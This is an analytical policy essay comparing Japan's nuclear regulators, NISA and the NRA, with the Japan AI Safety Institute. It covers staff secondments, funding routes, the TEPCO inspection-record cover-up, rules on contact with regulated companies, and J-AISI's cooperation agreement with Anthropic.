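The rule also leaves out companies, because it applies only to transfers to administrative bodies. A power company can lend an engineer to the NRA and take the engineer back afterwards. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement issued on 27 January during a general election campaign, reported from government data that the number of people on loan to the NRA from the private sector had risen considerably since 2012. Their employers included companies that the NRA regulates and those companies' subcontractors. Some worked in research, but others worked in the licensing departments and regional offices.

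CNIC acknowledged that these people were not a large share of the NRA's 1,064 staff. It also noted that the rules already forbid people on loan to do work related to the company that sent them, or to hold a post in which they could grant it a licence. Katsuta and Suzuki describe a three-year bar on people from nuclear businesses. This cannot apply to all staff, given CNIC's findings and the instruction in Article 6 to recruit from companies. It more plausibly applies to the commissioners.

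CNIC's evidence shows where people work but does not identify any decision they influenced. Its concern is still reasonable, because the safeguards cover only one kind of conflict. An engineer on loan from a power company is barred from reviewing that company's reactor but could review a competitor's, and a lenient decision on that reactor would set a precedent useful to both companies. The power companies' joint lobbying before 2011 shows how much their interests overlap.

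Such staff loans are common across the Japanese government. On 1 October 2025, the ministries had 2,956 people from private companies working on fixed terms, according to the government's yearly count. METI had 481 of them. The Cabinet Office's section for nuclear emergency planning had three, one each from Chubu Electric Power, Hokuriku Electric Power and the Japan Atomic Power Company, all of which own nuclear plants.

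### J-AISI's borrowed workforce

J-AISI depends on such arrangements much more than the NRA does. In December 2025 it had 35 staff, 20 of them full-time, according to AISI Japan's *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), the institute's guide for recruits. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a 7 April draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, gives a figure of 31, including people who also hold posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. The draft sets targets of 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The prime minister had asked for 200 in December 2025, to match Britain.

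Some of the growth should come from the ministries, which the government began asking for officials in February 2026. Under the draft plan, they would send 13, each for one or two years. Five would work on guidelines for fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education, and on data quality and a possible certification system. Three would work on security, three on administration, one on relations with institutes abroad, and one on a survey of how people use AI. A health ministry official might therefore help write the safety guideline for medical AI, then return to the ministry that has to get hospitals to use such AI. This would bring in knowledge of hospitals that few AI specialists have, but it would also repeat, on a small scale, NISA's pattern of officials moving between regulating an industry and promoting it.

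The rest have to come largely from companies and research bodies. When a company lends J-AISI an employee, IPA pays the company a salary on IPA's own scale. Specialists can come for two or three days a week. Full-time secondees go back to their company for one day each month, to report and to find out what the company needs. The guide advertises several benefits to employers:

- the secondee may pass on the latest information, as long as it is not confidential;
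- the company can propose groundwork that it thinks society needs, though J-AISI decides whether to take it up;
- J-AISI will give priority to the company's requests for seminar speakers;
- the company may bid for any J-AISI contract except those for projects on which its employee works directly.

These terms suit an institute that has to compete for talent, and an employer could accept them without any improper motive. But they make the employer a partner in the arrangement, which the NRA's safeguards try to prevent. The monthly visit is the weakest point because confidentiality covers only documents and test results, and someone who knows which risks J-AISI has started to worry about can help an AI developer without disclosing anything secret. The bidding rule is also narrow, since it keeps employers out of contracts only on their secondees' projects, whereas the NRA keeps its secondees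 away from any work that concerns their employers.

Akiko Murakami, J-AISI's executive director, also has a second job, as group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo. Her conflict of interest is milder than that of an AI developer's executive would be, because insurers mostly use AI instead of building large models. But J-AISI writes the guides on what companies like Sompo should check before they put an AI system to work, and stricter guides cost those companies money. Murakami began her career as an AI researcher at IBM, and the arrangement gave the institute a director with long experience of AI research and of running AI in a business, whom a civil service salary might not have attracted.

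### Would a no-return rule suit J-AISI?

A literal copy of the NRA's rule would bar J-AISI's staff from transferring to offices that promote AI, which under the Cabinet's AI plan could mean offices in nearly every ministry. The 13 officials could then not return to their home ministries, so hardly any would join J-AISI. Yet the rule would not cover staff on loan from companies, even though J-AISI's guide for recruits lists returning to the home company as a career path.

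Extending the rule to bar staff from later joining companies would probably do more harm than good at present. The NRA had about a thousand staff, a permanent legal task and the prospect of building its own profession, yet its head still warned of a shortage after three years. J-AISI has about 20 full-time people and cannot promise them a career. The people who know how to test a large AI model work mainly for companies and research institutes, and few would accept a job that barred them from their own field afterwards unless the pay made up for it.

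Restricting what borrowed staff do while they are at J-AISI would be more practical. The institute could adopt the NRA's ban on work that concerns a person's employer and extend it to competitors' products and to any benchmark the employer expects its products to be tested on. It could end the monthly reporting day, or limit it to personnel matters. People who test unreleased models could agree to wait some months before joining a company whose model they tested. None of these rules would be a burden for someone who comes to write a guide on data quality.

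A small permanent group would have to make the most important decisions, such as which models to test and whether to publish the results. This group should include the director, and the simplest change would be to make her post full-time. In December 2025, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed that J-AISI should be able to hire experts itself and pay them more than civil servants. Higher pay would do more for its independence than a no-return rule, since an institute that can hire its own people depends less on ministries and companies for staff. But the committee also proposed that every ministry send officials to J-AISI, which would make it less independent.

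### How the government paid for nuclear regulation

NISA's budget request went through METI. Much of the money for nuclear safety came from a tax on electricity sales. The government pays this tax into the power-development account of a special energy budget, which also funds grants to areas that accept power plants. The act that dissolved JNES, the public body that did technical work for NISA and then for the NRA, reflects this arrangement. When JNES merged into the NRA, its assets passed to the general budget, the power-development account and the special budget for rebuilding after the earthquake.

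The NRA's budget request now goes through the Ministry of the Environment. Article 6 of the supplementary provisions also required the government to secure money for the NRA's staff and equipment and to create a separate category for that money in the accounts. But the NRA still draws partly on the power-development account, so the reform changed who requests the money more than where it comes from.

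The tax that funds the NRA creates less of a conflict of interest than it appears to. It applies to electricity from any kind of power station, so the NRA does not lose income by keeping a reactor shut, whereas a regulator funded by fees from working reactors would have a reason to keep them running. The NRA also does not have to persuade METI's minister to fund its inspectors ahead of an energy project. Separation from METI does not, however, free it from having to persuade the finance ministry and a government that wants reactors back in service.

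### One grant to J-AISI, step by step

J-AISI gets part of its money by a longer route. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a project plan from January, traces one grant from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, which parliament passes during the year on top of the regular budget. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI from BRIDGE, a programme that helps research results reach the market. METI adds it to the operating grant it pays to IPA, and J-AISI, inside IPA, hires companies to do most of the work.

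These companies will study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and develop a tool to check for risks specific to them. They will also build a benchmark, with question-and-answer sets for training and testing models and a program to run the tests. Its topics include bias, false information, security, robotics and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. By March 2027 J-AISI should have delivered one guide, one tool, three datasets and one evaluation program, and designed a scheme for certifying AI systems.

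The plan's stated outcome is more private investment in AI. Its project diagram has arrows from J-AISI to the guides, tools and benchmarks, and from those to higher investment. METI argues that Japan is poorly prepared for advanced AI incidents whose causes are hard to find, and that this could hold back the use and development of AI. It expects companies to invest more if they can reliably tell which systems to trust.

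J-AISI's guidance on data quality rests on the same premise, which is reasonable up to a point, but a conflict arises when J-AISI has to set a threshold. If a draft benchmark failed most of the Japanese products that companies hope to sell next year, a stricter threshold would protect users, while a looser one would help the project reach its stated outcome before the next budget request. No one at METI would have to ask for the looser threshold, because J-AISI's staff would know which result their funders had said they wanted.

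The plan also sets no number of models to test and no goal for finding or fixing faults. It counts guides, tools and datasets, so J-AISI could deliver everything on the list without discovering that anything was unsafe. A second measure, such as the number of serious faults that developers corrected after a test, would help its staff defend their work when a finding was bad for business.

One form is limited evidence. The plan gives no figure for the rise in investment, and it would be hard to hold J-AISI responsible for a result that depends much more on interest rates and foreign chip supplies than on a guide to AI agents. BRIDGE exists to turn research into economic and social value, so any ministry that applies for its money has a reason to promise such value. This suggests that the pressure to promote AI comes from the Cabinet Office as much as from METI. The Cabinet Office's own draft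 plan for J-AISI sets the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Taking METI out of the chain would still leave the Cabinet Office, another promoter, at the start of it.

### J-AISI's budget and METI's support for developers

J-AISI received 380 million yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. A year later, the amount for strengthening it was 8.8 billion yen, about 23 times as much. Part of this will go to another research institute to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. The rest covers test methods for AI output in Japanese, guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, and preparations for testing advanced models before their release.

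The same economic package contained more than 400 billion yen for AI measures, so J-AISI's share was at most about 2 percent. Spending on AI adoption and computing power is bound to far exceed the cost of testing, so a low share does not by itself prove neglect. The division of responsibility is more revealing, because the METI minister must help build up the institute that tests AI models and also help produce a model that it may have to test. On 19 December 2025 the prime minister gave the METI minister and the minister in charge of AI the joint task of expanding J-AISI. In the same instructions, he or she told the METI minister to push ahead with a Japanese general-purpose model for robots, and told ministers to urge the companies in their fields to invest in AI.

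METI's main programme for developers is GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), which has run since February 2024. It helps companies pay for the computing power to train large models, and connects developers with companies that have data. *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (Tsuruoka, 2025), a presentation by an official in METI's AI industry office, describes the terms. In the first round, small companies and start-ups received a fixed grant, and large companies received half their computing costs. Later rounds have paid two-thirds of costs for smaller companies and half for large ones, and have also covered data preparation. The third round ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

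Tsuruoka gives rates for these subsidies but no total, so they can't be fully compared with J-AISI's budget. The presentation does list three prize funds of 350, 220 and 210 million yen, 780 million in total, for a GENIAC contest with entries in 2025 and judging in early 2026. The closest match in time is J-AISI's 380 million yen from the fiscal 2024 supplement, since a budget passed late in a fiscal year mostly pays for work in the next one. On that basis, METI offered about twice as much in prizes, in a side activity of GENIAC, as J-AISI had received in its supplement. The later 8.8 billion yen is more than eleven times the prize money, so the older figure alone would now be misleading. One of the contest's themes also rewards ways to find and reduce the risks of generative AI, so GENIAC is itself partly a safety programme.

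In its draft plan, the Cabinet Office found that J-AISI, on its earlier budget, had been unable to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and had not looked for deliberate malfunctions or hidden back doors in AI systems. It blamed a lack of people and money, and concluded that J-AISI had therefore produced only guides for companies. The automatic testing tool that J-AISI published came from outside contractors, including the electronics company NEC, which also develops AI models. J-AISI also shared datasets with other countries under its own name, but a national research institute had made them.

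Even without a hostile ministry, an institute in this position would struggle to find awkward faults, because it lacks the means to look for them and has to ask companies in the industry to build its instruments. The increase in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget could change this, but it is hard to fund permanent jobs this way because nobody can count on the next supplementary budget. The Liberal Democratic Party's committee therefore asked for a stable operating grant from both the Cabinet Office and METI. Having two funders would make it harder for either one to punish J-AISI by cutting its money, but it would offer less protection against a growth target, because both funders want one.

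## How it deals with the companies it examines

Even a well-funded safety body gets most of its facts from the companies it examines. They run the equipment, keep the records and employ most of the people who can interpret them. If the safety body can't check an answer, it has to accept it or ask the company again. After repeated requests, it also has a reason to avoid offending the company, which can reply more slowly and volunteer less information. This can happen even if neither the company nor the ministry has bad intentions.

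Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, a commentary written soon after the Fukushima accident, treats a lack of resources, poor expertise and capture as separate kinds of regulatory failure. Brookings saw no evidence that NISA was short of resources. It criticised NISA for leaving risk assessment largely to the plant operators and for publishing voluntary guidelines instead of binding rules. It also noted that 11 of the 19 members of a panel that revised nuclear standards in 2005 came from the industry. Poor expertise and capture are hard to separate in such a case, because an agency that relies on experts from an industry is likely to adopt some of the industry's opinions.

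### The TEPCO inspection records

On 3 July 2000 the trade ministry, METI's predecessor, received a letter from a man in the United States who had worked on inspections at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric (GE). He wrote that he had to sign a false report on a 1989 inspection of Unit 1. The report left out six cracks in the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. He thought the cracks were bad enough to require a new dryer. The dates come from a chronology that Japan's Atomic Energy Commission published in November 2002.

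The ministry telephoned TEPCO the next day and asked for a voluntary answer, according to TEPCO's account of September 2002. TEPCO replied in writing a day later that its records showed three cracks and that it had reported the two it considered serious enough. The ministry then had TEPCO, the company under suspicion, ask GE for its records. When GE's subsidiary answered that it no longer had any, two TEPCO employees visited the subsidiary's Fukushima office to see how it kept its files, and TEPCO told the ministry what they found. Officials visited the plant on 28 September, nearly three months after the letter arrived, and inspected records and some discarded dryer parts.

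A second letter in November concerned a GE engineer's dismissal over a wrench left inside a reactor. On 25 December the ministry gave TEPCO documents about both allegations. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), citing unnamed sources, reported that the documents carried the informant's signature and included records of his conversations with officials. It described the handover as a leak by NISA that breached government policy.

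The ministry gave TEPCO the informant's name twelve days before NISA was created. The office handling the letters belonged to the energy agency, so the people who disclosed the name worked for the body that planned Japan's nuclear expansion. In August the informant had asked the ministry not to identify him, but in November he said it could tell those concerned. A committee that METI set up in September 2002 to review the investigation still called the disclosure extremely inappropriate. TEPCO had not necessarily needed his name to look into the allegations, and the ministry had also shown it private information about him.

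NISA took over the case in January 2001 and kept questioning TEPCO about it. Early on, NISA decided that the law on safety reports, which protected a plant operator's employees, also covered a contractor's employees. In June it suggested that TEPCO ask GE again. TEPCO reported in August that the GE manager responsible had left the company and that TEPCO's own former site manager could not remember how many cracks there had been. On 11 October, fifteen months after the first letter, NISA decided to contact GE directly.

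The case then moved much faster. GE found a copy of the 1989 inspection report but, because it owed TEPCO a duty of confidentiality, asked for TEPCO's permission before giving the report to NISA. TEPCO took almost three weeks to agree. On 19 March 2002 GE told NISA that other inspection reports might also contain alterations. When NISA informed the public on 29 August, nearly 26 months after the letter, the number of suspected cases had grown to 29, dating from the late 1980s and the 1990s.

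*Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* (2002), an article in CNIC's newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo, reports that NISA explained the delay by saying it had needed time to protect the whistleblower and had not known whether it had the right to investigate. The first reason is hard to accept after what happened in December 2000. The second is more believable, since the reporting system was new, but METI's committee found that NISA should have used its legal power much earlier to demand a report from TEPCO. The committee also criticised NISA for not contacting the whistleblower directly early on, and doubted that it had ever had a basic policy of publishing promptly.

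NISA assured the public on 29 August that the equipment still in use posed no immediate serious danger. Nuke Info Tokyo objected that this assurance rested on TEPCO's calculations, and TEPCO's account largely supports this objection. The company had reported its conclusion to NISA on 9 August, after GE's engineers had also judged the equipment safe, but delivered the final safety report only on 28 August. The conclusion may well have been right, but NISA had only one day to check the final report before making its announcement.

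By October NISA had found possible breaches of technical standards or record-keeping duties in six of the 29 cases, and nothing wrong in 13. TEPCO then admitted that compressed air had been pumped into the containment during the government's leak tests at Unit 1 in 1991 and 1992, making the leakage look smaller than it was. NISA prepared to shut the reactor for a year.

NISA could be severe once it had the facts, but it was slow to get them from anyone except TEPCO. It largely left alone an informant who was willing to talk, and for over a year it went through TEPCO to reach a contractor that had its own files. None of these accounts mentions an order from a minister to go slowly. The case is therefore stronger evidence that NISA depended on the company than that its host ministry pressured it, although the energy agency's officials had started handling the case this way before NISA took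 over.

### JNES and the inspection checklist

NISA also had a technical support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), which helped it inspect nuclear plants. JNES was an incorporated administrative agency, like IPA. In principle, it gave NISA its own source of expertise, so inspectors did not have to rely on what operators told them.

In November 2011 the Mainichi newspaper reported that JNES had been copying its inspection documents from plant operators' drafts. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021) says the resulting checklist was almost identical to one that operators had prepared on JNES's instructions. Many JNES employees had previously worked for power companies or reactor builders. The foundation infers that these connections let companies keep unwelcome items off the list and delay expensive safety measures.

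The copying is better documented than its effect. An operator knows its own plant, so asking it for a first draft is an understandable way to save time, and the draft can be thorough even if the operator has an interest in leaving things out. The foundation doesn't identify an item that JNES should have checked but didn't, which would be needed to show that the companies gained. But an inspector who starts from the company's list is unlikely to notice what is missing from it, so JNES needed enough knowledge to write its own list, at least for comparison.

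JNES merged into the NRA's secretariat in March 2014. The merger put technical specialists and the officials who used their advice in one organisation, but it did not ensure that they were skilled enough. In 2016, IAEA reviewers criticised the competence of the NRA's inspectors and found that the law did not assure them free access to plants. The NRA sent staff to train with the American regulator and started its own courses, and a follow-up mission in January 2020 acknowledged the progress. A senior TEPCO official told the foundation that inspectors had become much quicker to see what kind of accident a piece of equipment could cause. TEPCO has reasons to be polite about its regulator, but the official probably did not invent his further remark that the company now had to improve its own inspectors to keep up.

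### Expertise or a new organisation?

In October 2011, while the government was still planning NISA's replacement, two nuclear specialists argued that it was concentrating on the organisation's form when the expertise of senior managers was more urgent. Their article later appeared in English as *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021). In their view, a new agency would inherit NISA's weakness if its leaders still came on loan from ministries and left after a short posting.

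NISA had five heads between January 2001 and August 2011, when a sixth took over, so each lasted about two years on average. Commissioners served five-year terms in the United States and six-year terms in France, while the heads of Sweden's regulator stayed for about seven years. As of 2005, the four most recent directors of the American office that oversees reactors had all had more than 20 years' experience in nuclear safety. NISA made up for its lack of expertise by putting university academics on advisory committees. The IAEA allows a regulator to use outside experts but requires it to have full-time staff who can judge their work.

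Morimoto and Sawada also recommended a formal process for dissent. At the American regulator, staff who disagree with its position on a safety question can submit a written opinion, which a panel must review. If dissatisfied with the outcome, they can appeal to the commissioners or the chief executive, and ask for the result to be published. Such a process would have given Kobayashi a way around the section chiefs who kept him from raising the Jogan tsunami with the NSC in 2010. It could also help the NRA's staff, who have no NSC to turn to.

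The 2010 case also shows the limits of their main argument. NISA's leaders knew about the tsunami problem from Moriyama. More expert leaders might have taken it more seriously, but a fuel plan with a deadline would still have given them a reason not to. Likewise, telephoning GE in the TEPCO records case didn't require deep knowledge of steam dryers. Morimoto and Sawada didn't oppose separation. They wanted parliament to approve the new agency's head, and they wanted its managers to stay out of ministries that promote the industry. They also admitted that some of their assertions lacked firm support. Their argument works best as a warning that a legally independent regulator with inexperienced managers will keep depending on companies.

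### The NRA's rules on meetings

The NRA adopted a transparency policy on the day it opened in September 2012. Its commission meets in public and publishes minutes and papers. When three or more commissioners discuss regulation elsewhere, the date, the names of those present, a summary and the papers also become public. The current version of the policy, in force since January 2023, applies similar rules to private meetings with operators, reactor manufacturers, their subsidiaries and their associations:

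- Companies must book in advance, and at least two members of staff attend. A commissioner who meets a company brings a member of staff.
- The NRA publishes the date, names, a summary and any papers, normally within a week.
- A meeting of more than five minutes counts as a regulatory discussion, whatever the topic.
- Staff may not use emails or other documents to hold what is really a meeting, and must share with colleagues anything they send to a company.
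- Orders, guidance and requests to companies have to be in writing, if necessary after the event in an emergency.

The policy exempts trade secrets, information about the physical protection of nuclear material, and inspection plans that only work if the company doesn't know them. Records of inspection meetings are published only as part of a later report. Within these limits the NRA is thorough. Its log for 2025 includes a three-minute call by the outgoing and incoming directors of a nuclear research agency.

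Some of these rules came from a lapse within the NRA's first five months. An official held long meetings with an operator without a colleague present, and gave the company a draft of an expert panel's assessment before it was public. In its decision of 6 February 2013, the NRA traced this to earlier meetings that were supposedly about procedure. In them, the company had asked how the discussion would proceed, urged the NRA to hear a wider range of experts and requested a chance to present its own views. The original policy did not make clear whether such talks counted as regulatory discussions. The NRA then extended the rules to talks about procedure, introduced the five-minute limit and required two officials at every meeting. It also had managers register the next day's appointments with a central office, so that its leaders could see who was meeting whom.

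This was a quick and sensible response to a familiar way of gaining influence. Someone who can help choose the experts or the timetable may be able to influence the outcome without arguing about the reactor. The NRA also published its own account of the failure but did not name the official or the company.

Under the January 2023 amendment, which followed the dispute over reactor lifetimes, the NRA began to publish records of its meetings with promoting offices. The amendment lists the offices to which the no-return rule applies. In METI these are mostly the energy agency's leadership and its electricity and gas department, along with parts of the regional bureaus. The list also covers certain offices in the science ministry and the Cabinet Office, but it leaves out most of METI. The rules for promoting offices are also weaker than those for operators. Staff may exchange substantive emails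 with the energy agency if they keep the records that public-archive law requires, while the policy in principle forbids such emails with operators.

### Did the NRA keep too far away?

Several experts think the NRA kept too much distance from companies. *Creating the “shape of this country”*, Kazuto Suzuki's conclusion to a private commission's report ten years after the accident, quotes a January 2020 interview with George Apostolakis, who sat on the American regulator's commission from 2010 to 2014. Apostolakis said the NRA had felt it must prove its independence, "so they isolated themselves", and that this explained why its rules were so strict. He also thought the cost of the rules was killing the industry.

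Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, had argued its side before the same commission in November 2019. He said all dialogue between regulators and operators should be "fully open", because he feared the public would grow suspicious if they talked in private. Operators could not say anything peculiar with the public watching, he said, and if the discussions became a formality, people would notice and the participants would lose credibility.

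Suzuki was not persuaded. He compares the NRA to a teacher who sets homework, and thinks operators now aim to pass instead of looking for further ways to improve safety. A company that the public distrusts can hardly argue at an open meeting that a rule is too expensive to follow, even if a cheaper method would work as well. TEPCO executives told the commission that requirements settled in public discussion sometimes proved impractical. Suzuki would prefer the NRA to set goals, let each operator propose how to meet them, and then check the proposal.

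Suzuki also mentions press reports that NRA members had settled a policy on volcanic ash with officials in private before the public meeting on it. He leaves open whether the reports are true. If they are, the NRA had the disadvantages of openness but not all of its benefits, because formal meetings made candour difficult and the real discussion took place in private.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes a case in which poor communication contributed to reactor shutdowns. The 2013 rules required each plant to build a backup facility from which staff could control the reactors after a terrorist attack. Companies first had five years from July 2013, but in January 2016 the NRA changed this to five years from the approval of each plant's construction plan. In 2019 companies asked for another extension and the NRA refused, so in 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down two reactors and Kansai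 Electric had to shut down one. The foundation argues that the NRA should have discussed construction times with companies in public before setting the requirement, though it also blames the companies for their optimistic estimates.

This case against keeping the regulator at a distance from companies is weaker than it looks. The shutdowns cost money and reduced the electricity supply, but the NRA was enforcing a safety deadline, whereas NISA had failed to enforce one when TEPCO put off its seismic report until 2016. The NRA's openness rules did not prevent the discussion that the foundation wanted, because it would have been public. Apostolakis complains about expense, and strict rules may be inefficient, but their cost to the industry does not show that they add nothing to safety.

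The NRA's own experience is better evidence that distance can do harm. In November 2021 it acknowledged that its rules were discouraging its researchers from exchanging ideas at academic conferences, because even a conversation there with someone from a regulated company needed a published summary. It exempted the researchers because it thought it should encourage such exchanges. The IAEA's 2020 mission also thought that more communication with the industry would improve safety, provided the NRA remained independent. But this is a poor reason to bring back private meetings, because Japan could have more dialogue in the open. France's regulator, which also separated from a promoting ministry, in 2006, discusses safety standards openly with the main operator and a public institute of nuclear experts.

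### J-AISI's memorandum with Anthropic

This trade-off is harder for J-AISI. The NRA can keep an operator at a distance because the operator must supply information to get the permit it needs, but no AI developer needs anything comparable from J-AISI.

On 29 October 2025 J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a set of slides from early 2026, summarises the main areas of cooperation as sharing information and good practice on evaluating models, developing tools and benchmarks to measure models' abilities and risks, and exchanging views on trends and future technology. The summary doesn't mention testing models before release, although the same slides note that the US institute has agreements for this with Anthropic and OpenAI.

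Voluntary cooperation can give an evaluator much more than an ordinary customer gets. A developer can provide an unreleased model, or a version without the usual safeguards so that testers can see its full capabilities. It can share its own test results and have its engineers explain them. It can also report misuse that outsiders would have trouble detecting. The Cabinet Office's slides include a summary of Anthropic's findings about cyberattacks that used Claude, among them a September 2025 campaign in which people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Without access to Anthropic's records, a safety institute could hardly have discovered the campaign and would find Anthropic's account of it just as hard to check.

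A developer that provides these things voluntarily can also stop. It could send the next model after the release date, or leave the safeguards on. It could make fewer engineers available, or describe an incident in general terms and withhold the logs. Most of these changes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary delays. J-AISI could still test a public version as a customer, and any downloadable model, but it would lose the chance to find a dangerous fault before release.

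An institute that knows a developer can withdraw access has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer never makes a threat. The pressure is strongest when one company provides most of the access. The developer is under pressure too, because withdrawing access after a bad result may make it look as if it has something to hide. But this only restrains the developer if people know what access it used to give.

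On the day of the signing, Anthropic's chief executive paid a courtesy call on Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, with J-AISI's director present. Takaichi thanked the company for cooperating with J-AISI on safety, working with the government and supporting start-ups, then said she hoped for further investment, such as a development centre in Japan. J-AISI's director thus heard her government ask a favour of a company whose models she may have to criticise. It is not improper for a prime minister to ask for investment, and the slides record no link between the investment and the safety work. But at NISA the goals of promotion usually reached the safety staff through the ministry, whereas here they came up at the same meeting as the safety agreement.

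The Liberal Democratic Party's committee on AI wants J-AISI to sign more such agreements and to have developers worldwide commission it to evaluate advanced models before release. This would give J-AISI work and experience, but developers would be free to choose a more lenient evaluator. Several agreements would be safer than one, because J-AISI could lose a partner without losing most of its access.

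### What J-AISI publishes

J-AISI opens its methods to the kind of scrutiny that JNES's checklist would have benefited from. Its testing tool is open source, so critics can see the exact questions it sends to an AI system and how it scores the answers. In October 2025 J-AISI set up a task force of about ten companies to comment on the tool, and in February 2026 it presented their discussions at a public meeting with about 100 participants.

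The Japan AI Safety Institute publishes much less detail about its contacts with companies than the NRA does. Its status report for 2025 names Anthropic as a partner and Microsoft among the organisations it consulted about certification. Elsewhere the report lists an "exchange of opinions with overseas AI-related companies", with no names, dates or topics. The comparison with the NRA is a little unfair because an annual report is normally less detailed than a meeting log, but it shows what an outsider can learn from each.

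| Subject | NRA | J-AISI's status report |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with a company | Date, names, summary and papers, normally within a week | Some partners named, others described only as a group |
| Industry associations | The same rules as for companies | Eleven IT industry groups join discussions on AI security; no names given |
| Promoting ministry | Records of meetings with nuclear promotion offices | METI named as joint secretariat for the AI guidelines for business |
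| Technical methods | Papers from public meetings and reviews | Guides, source code and test data |

The difference matters most where companies help write the tests. In October 2025, J-AISI started a project to build safety benchmarks "from the developer's point of view", with subcommittees for benchmark design and sample data. Developers know where their systems fail, and a benchmark that ignores how people build AI would be little use. But developers could also use that knowledge to keep out questions their products would answer badly. Publishing the finished benchmark lets others look for gaps, and a record of what each participant proposed or opposed would help them see how those gaps arose.

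### Contact rules that need no new law

The NRA's commission adopted its transparency policy itself, without an act of parliament. J-AISI's director and steering committee could adopt a similar policy, with IPA's agreement where IPA's rules on information apply. J-AISI would not need powers over developers to do so, because most of the rules would bind its own staff.

It could start by publishing a log of meetings about particular models, benchmarks or evaluations, with the date, attendees and subject of each. Two staff members should attend each meeting. Logging every three-minute greeting would waste effort at an institute with about 20 full-time staff, and the NRA's experience suggests exempting conferences from the beginning. The log should include meetings with METI officials who support AI developers, and it should cover emails, since the NRA's looser rule for ministries leaves an obvious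 gap.

Sharing draft findings with developers needs a stricter rule. A developer should be able to correct factual errors and point out details that would help an attacker, but the NRA's lapse in 2013 shows the danger of leaving these exchanges to one official. J-AISI could send every draft through the same office, allow a fixed number of days for comments and publish the developer's objections with the final result. If a flaw is dangerous, J-AISI can delay publication until the developer has fixed it.

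The record should also show what access J-AISI had. J-AISI could publish its memorandums, apart from any confidential passages, and state in each evaluation which version of the model it tested, for how long and with which safeguards. It could also report what it asked for and did not get. Some developers might then offer less access, a serious drawback for an institute that has only begun to build its own testing capacity. But without this information, readers can't tell a model that passed a demanding test from one that J-AISI could barely examine, and a developer can reduce access without anyone outside noticing. Agreeing on these terms before the first test would be easier than adding them after a bad result.

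Finally, J-AISI could set up a confidential channel for safety reports from people who work at AI companies. METI's committee recommended in 2002 that outside experts supervise NISA's handling of such reports, and the NRA's procedure for them includes a dedicated investigation committee. J-AISI could not protect an informant from dismissal without legal backing, but it could promise to keep the person's documents to itself and put the allegation in its own words before asking the company about it.

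## Whether separation improves safety: the evidence

Japan took nuclear regulation out of METI on the theory that NISA had failed because it was part of the ministry. If the theory is right, the move should have made the regulator better at its job, and other safety bodies inside ministries that promote an industry may also need to be moved out. But NISA had other weaknesses, and some of them could remain after such a move.

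### Why NISA failed

Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Preventing Another Fukushima*, welcomed the move out of METI but thought NISA's most fundamental failing was its apparent belief that a major accident was not possible. They wrote that perhaps only this belief could explain why NISA had no rules for a long loss of power at a plant and did not insist on robust procedures for severe accidents. They also thought NISA relied too much on experts from the industry. The government had stopped senior regulators from retiring into top industry jobs, but regulators still hired safety experts from the companies. Acton and Hibbs suspected that this had narrowed NISA's thinking, so that it concentrated on earthquakes and neglected other dangers.

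A shared belief in safety is a good explanation for the missing rules on power loss but a poor one for NISA's handling of TEPCO's seismic checks, because NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement and accepted the delay anyway. It also fits poorly with the 2010 tsunami episode, which showed that at least some people at NISA could imagine the problem.

Weak legal powers are another possible explanation. Brookings suggested that NISA may not have had the authority to order changes at plants, but added that NISA did not forcefully use the authority it had. Japan had no back-fitting law, so NISA would have struggled to impose a new standard on an old reactor. But it could penalise deception, as it showed in 2002 when it prepared to shut a TEPCO reactor for a year. METI may also bear some responsibility for the lack of a back-fitting law, because Japanese ministries draft most of the bills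 that parliament passes and METI was the obvious ministry to propose one for power reactors.

NISA's poor expertise is also hard to separate from METI's influence, because METI's personnel system kept moving NISA's managers to other posts before they had learned the subject. But a regulator in any ministry could have inexperienced managers, and moving NISA to the Ministry of the Environment would not by itself have improved its staff's knowledge of tsunamis.

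NISA's pattern of leniency helps to tell these explanations apart. If METI's wishes mattered, NISA should have been most lenient with companies when METI had a project at stake. The 2010 fuel plan fits, but it is only one well-documented episode. NISA was also patient with TEPCO's late seismic report, but no comparable METI project is known to have been involved, and TEPCO's lobbying alone explains that patience. METI's influence therefore probably made NISA worse without being the only reason it failed.

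### The Nuclear Safety Commission as a test case

The NSC is the closest thing Japan had to an experiment in separation. It dealt with the same reactors and companies as NISA in the same years but was outside METI. If METI's control had been the whole problem, the NSC should have been noticeably tougher than NISA.

The Nuclear Safety Commission's (NSC) own guidelines left out long power losses. The commission also gave up on a 5-kilometre evacuation zone in 2006, partly because NISA objected. *劣化する原子力規制* (2026), a set of slides by the environmental group FoE Japan that criticises today's regulator, describes both the NSC and NISA as captives of the power companies.

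The NSC, which was outside METI, did better on earthquakes. Its revised guide of 2006 raised the standard and led to seismic checks, but NISA, which was inside METI, let TEPCO leave those checks unfinished. This case is modest evidence for separation.

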